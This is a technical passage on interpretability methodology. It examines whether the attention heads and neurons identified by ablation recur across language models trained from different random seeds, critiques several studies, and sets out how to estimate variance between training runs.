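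Bali and colleagues also ablated heads and measured how much perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose. Ablating less stable heads tended to raise it more, especially in later layers, and they suggest that the most critical components may be the hardest to replicate. But the correlations within each layer were small and noisy, and perplexity on general text is a poor measure of which heads matter for induction.

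### Xu's six seeds

The most direct test of whether important heads recur comes from Xu's 51-million-parameter model. Xu trained it on the code-word task from six seeds, and every run learned the task. Without using ablation, Xu then selected the heads whose variation in output across prompts changed most during training. A head that always attends to the same place has nearly the same output on every prompt, while the output of a head that fetches the code word varies with the word.

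Because head numbers can't be compared across runs, the results are clearer as counts per layer. The model has eight layers, numbered from 0, with 16 heads each:

| Seed | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 271 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 149 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 256 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 123 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 314 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Xu emphasises that every seed uses different heads and notes the few that recur, such as head 13 of layer 7 in three seeds. Neither observation means much, because the numbering of heads within each layer is arbitrary. The striking difference is that one seed's selected heads are in the first layer, while those of the other five seeds are in the last three layers.

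Xu tested seed 42, the model in the earlier whole-layer comparison, most thoroughly. After 4,000 training steps, zeroing its four heads together lowered accuracy by 0.692, but zeroing them separately did much less:

| Head of layer 0 removed | Accuracy | Drop | Attention to the code word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 | 0.146 |
| 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 | 0.139 |
| 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 | 0.228 |
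| 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 | 0.268 |

The single drops add up to 0.366, just over half of the joint drop, so the heads are partly redundant. All four heads attended to the code word far more than the other heads in the layer did, which supports Xu's view that they fetch it. Attention heads in the last two layers contributed little. Zeroing all 32 of them lowered accuracy only from 0.843 to 0.826, and from 0.995 to 0.941 after 10,000 steps.

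In seed 271, zeroing the four selected heads in layers 6 and 7 lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273, while zeroing random heads from those layers lowered it only to 0.518. This is good evidence that late attention heads matter for recall in seed 271 but hardly matter in seed 42.

Xu then zeroed layer-0 heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 in seed 271, the same head numbers as in seed 42. Accuracy fell from 0.526 to 0.251. Xu concludes that both seeds use these four heads and that seed 271 also uses late heads.

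Permutation symmetry makes this conclusion very doubtful. If seed 271 had four special heads in layer 0, the chance that they would occupy the same four slots as in seed 42 is 1 in 1,820. The chance would be higher if the two runs had started from the same weights and differed only in data order, but Xu says only that the random seeds were different. More likely, removing almost any four layer-0 heads harms recall in seed 271, either because many heads in the layer contribute to recall or because the ablation damages the model in general. Zeroing other sets of four heads from that layer would test this, but Xu's table has no such control for seed 271. It also doesn't give the loss on ordinary text after the ablation.

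Xu's account is also inconsistent. Xu writes in a figure caption that removing one seed's heads from another seed's model has no effect. Removing seed 271's late heads from seed 42 hardly changed accuracy, but removing seed 42's heads from seed 271 halved it. Xu also gives seed 42's accuracy at step 800 as 0.5 in one place and 0.982 in another.

The study is a single-author preprint, and it used zero ablation throughout, so its results might differ under mean ablation. The difference between early and late layers is worth replicating, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that two seeds share four numbered heads.

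### One induction head or two

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, trained a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLP layers from four seeds. They counted heads by function:

| Run | Previous-token heads in the first layer | Induction heads in the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 (numbers 1 and 4) | 2 (numbers 6 and 7) |
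| Seed 2 | 1 (number 1) | 1 (number 0) |
| Seed 3 | 1 (number 4) | 1 (number 6) |
| Seed 4 | 2 (numbers 0 and 3) | 2 (numbers 1 and 3) |

All four runs developed both halves of the induction mechanism, but they differed in how many heads formed each half. A head numbered 6 does induction in two of the runs, a coincidence that could mislead someone comparing head numbers across runs.

A second induction head may serve a different function from the first. In the original run, ablating head 6 mainly hurt predictions of repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters, which are common in code. Ablation damage on general text made head 7 easy to identify, but not head 6. The ranking of these two heads could therefore depend on how much code the test text contains.

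Heads with the same function also developed in similar ways, as measured by how sensitive the loss was to small changes in each head's weights during training. Groups defined by the shape of these sensitivity curves in the original run mostly identified the right heads in the other three runs. Matching heads by development avoids the numbering problem, but it requires checkpoints saved throughout training.

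### The same ability in different layers

Larger collections of seeds are now public. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia models, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes. It examined benchmark performance, internal representations and the development of the weights, and found language modelling largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Comparing ablation rankings across these runs would be a natural next step.

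Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used nine seeds of Pythia-14M, the smallest Pythia model, to study how a model interprets ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb", for example, "marinated" shows that "lamb" means meat. They looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. The models learned to interpret ambiguous words on much the same schedule in every seed, and attention to the settling word increased most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 in roughly half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

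Averaging damage over runs with different seeds can give a result that matches none of them. Suppose removing the key head raises the loss by 0.2 nats, and that head is in layer 3 in half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. The average damage is then 0.1 nats for each layer, as if every model relied equally on both layers. Showing each run separately avoids this mistake.

Rivière and Trott didn't ablate heads in the models trained from the nine seeds, so those results show where the attention pattern appears but not which heads the models need. In the main Pythia-14M model, they set the query and key weights of two layer-3 heads to zero, which makes a head attend evenly to all earlier tokens without removing its output. This did more harm than doing the same to other heads in the layer. Rivière and Trott say that all the seeds saw the training data in the same order, whereas *PolyPythias*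 mentions different data orders. If the orders differed, the change of layer could come from either the data order or the initial weights.

In the most recent comparison, *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models of GPT-2 small's design, trained by the same recipe from different seeds, on the two-name task. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads with the same heads' outputs on a second prompt, rather than removing the heads. The second prompt had a different correct name, and they counted how often the model switched to that name. They defined the circuit's size as the number of heads in the smallest set that caused this switch more than 90% of the time. They tried all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 prompt pairs.

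Each of the five models needed two heads, and in each model exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs was enough. OpenAI's original GPT-2 small needed three, but its training differed in more than the seed. At a threshold of 95%, some seeds needed two heads and others three, although all were at least 98.9% accurate. This difference may matter less than it sounds, because the circuit size is two if a pair succeeds 95.1% of the time but larger if the best pair succeeds 94.9% of the time. In one run, the size at this threshold went from two to three and back during the second half of training. Reporting the success rate of the best single head, pair and trio would show how close each run is to the threshold.

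These results concern whether a few heads are enough to redirect the answer. They don't show how much damage removing those heads would do, and backup heads could make that damage small. None of the studies described here ranked every head by mean-ablation damage to one task in models trained from several seeds, so how closely such rankings agree is still largely unknown.

### Neurons that recur

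Neurons are harder to match because each one has thousands of possible partners, and some will correlate well by chance. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this when comparing five GPT-2 small models. For each neuron in one model, it finds the highest correlation between that neuron's activations and those of any neuron in another model, across 5 million tokens. It then subtracts the highest correlation found after randomly mixing the second model's neurons, and calls the neuron universal if the difference exceeds 0.5.

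At the last of three checkpoints, 5.7% of neurons met this standard, or about 2,100 per model. With a cut-off of 0.4 the share was 11.3%, and with 0.6 it was 2.4%. Over 80% of the universal neurons found at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The term "universal" is somewhat loose, because a neuron only had to match a neuron in one other model, not in all four.

Zeroing the universal neurons raised the loss and changed the model's predictions much more than zeroing the others. The effect was by far the largest in the first layer, where ablation is likely to cause general damage. Nandan and colleagues say that the control zeroed *all* the non-universal neurons and had minimal effect. If so, GPT-2 small works almost normally with about 94% of its MLP neurons set to zero. That is very hard to believe, since mean-ablating only 1,000 random neurons raised the loss on ordinary text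 by 0.05 nats in the earlier study of GPT-2 small. Perhaps the control zeroed fewer neurons than described.

If the result holds for equal numbers of neurons from the same layers, correlation across seeds could help researchers choose neurons to ablate. The result would still not show that the same neurons matter for a particular task, because the study measured damage on general text. Zeroing may also exaggerate the importance of neurons with a large average activation, and correlation doesn't account for that average.

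### The trained model as the unit

Testing a thousand prompts on one model gives a precise estimate for that model and no information about how much the next training run will differ. A simple way to separate the two kinds of variation is to write the damage in model $m$ on prompt $s$ as

$$\Delta_{m,s} = \mu + u_m + e_{m,s},$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all possible training runs, $u_m$ is the model's departure from that average, and $e_{m,s}$ is the variation between prompts within the model. If $u_m$ has standard deviation $\tau$ and $e_{m,s}$ has standard deviation $\sigma$, then testing $M$ models on $n$ independent prompts each gives an average damage with a standard error of

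$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Mn}}.$$

More prompts reduce only the second term. Take $\tau = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ nats:

| Models | Prompts per model | Standard error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.136 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.134 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.096 |

A bootstrap over the prompts in the first row would give a standard error of only 0.016, because it holds the model fixed. With five models, using ten times as many prompts hardly improves the estimate. Testing ten models on 100 prompts each takes as many runs as testing one model on 1,000 prompts, although training the extra models takes far more compute.

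The researcher should first average over prompts within each model, then calculate the standard error from the resulting numbers, one per model. These numbers must be comparable across runs, such as the damage from removing all heads that meet a fixed definition of an induction head. The replacement means must come from each model's own activations, because another run's average would be an arbitrary vector. Using the same prompts in every model makes comparisons between models more precise, but all the models then share any error from the choice of prompts, so adding models won't reduce it.

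Confidence intervals are wide when there are few seeds. With five models, a 95% interval extends 2.8 estimated standard errors on either side of the average, and with two models it extends 12.7. Counts are also uncertain. All five models in the study by He and colleagues needed two heads at the 90% threshold, but there would be at least a 5% chance of this result even if 45% of such training runs needed some other number. The selected heads were in the first layer for one of Xu's six seeds, which is compatible with a true share of such seeds anywhere from 0.4% to 64%.

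Explaining why seeds differ requires even more models. Xu observes that seed 271, which depends on both early and late heads, recalled code words over longer distances more accurately than seed 42 (0.66 compared with 0.33), and links this to seed 271's broader circuit. But any two runs that differ in mechanism will probably also differ in performance, so a single pair can't show that one difference caused the other.

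### When baselines differ

Seeds can reach different levels of performance, and the ceiling effect makes the damage differ even if the mechanism is the same. If removing a head lowers the correct token's logit by 3, the loss rises by 0.17 nats in a model that gave the token a probability of 0.99 and by 1.57 in one that gave it 0.80. Normalising the damage doesn't remove this ninefold difference, because the two models' margins over uniform guessing are nearly equal. Logit difference is therefore the better measure for comparing seeds.

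Drops in accuracy are also hard to compare between seeds when the intact models differ in accuracy. Removing the selected heads lowered accuracy by 0.69 in Xu's seed 42 and by 0.25 in seed 271, where intact accuracy was only 0.526. The second drop is about a third the size of the first, but as shares of intact accuracy the drops are 82% and 48%. A good part of the apparent difference between the two sets of heads therefore comes from the difference in intact accuracy.

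Xu also tested the two models at different points in training: seed 271 after 2,000 steps, and seed 42 after 800, 4,000 and 10,000. The important heads can change during training. In Pythia-14M, Rivière and Trott found that disabling one layer-3 head hurt most early in training and disabling another hurt most later. Two seeds that go through the same stages at different speeds would therefore seem to use different mechanisms if tested at the same step. Testing each seed at several checkpoints, and comparing those with similar performance before ablation, can help distinguish a delay from a lasting difference.
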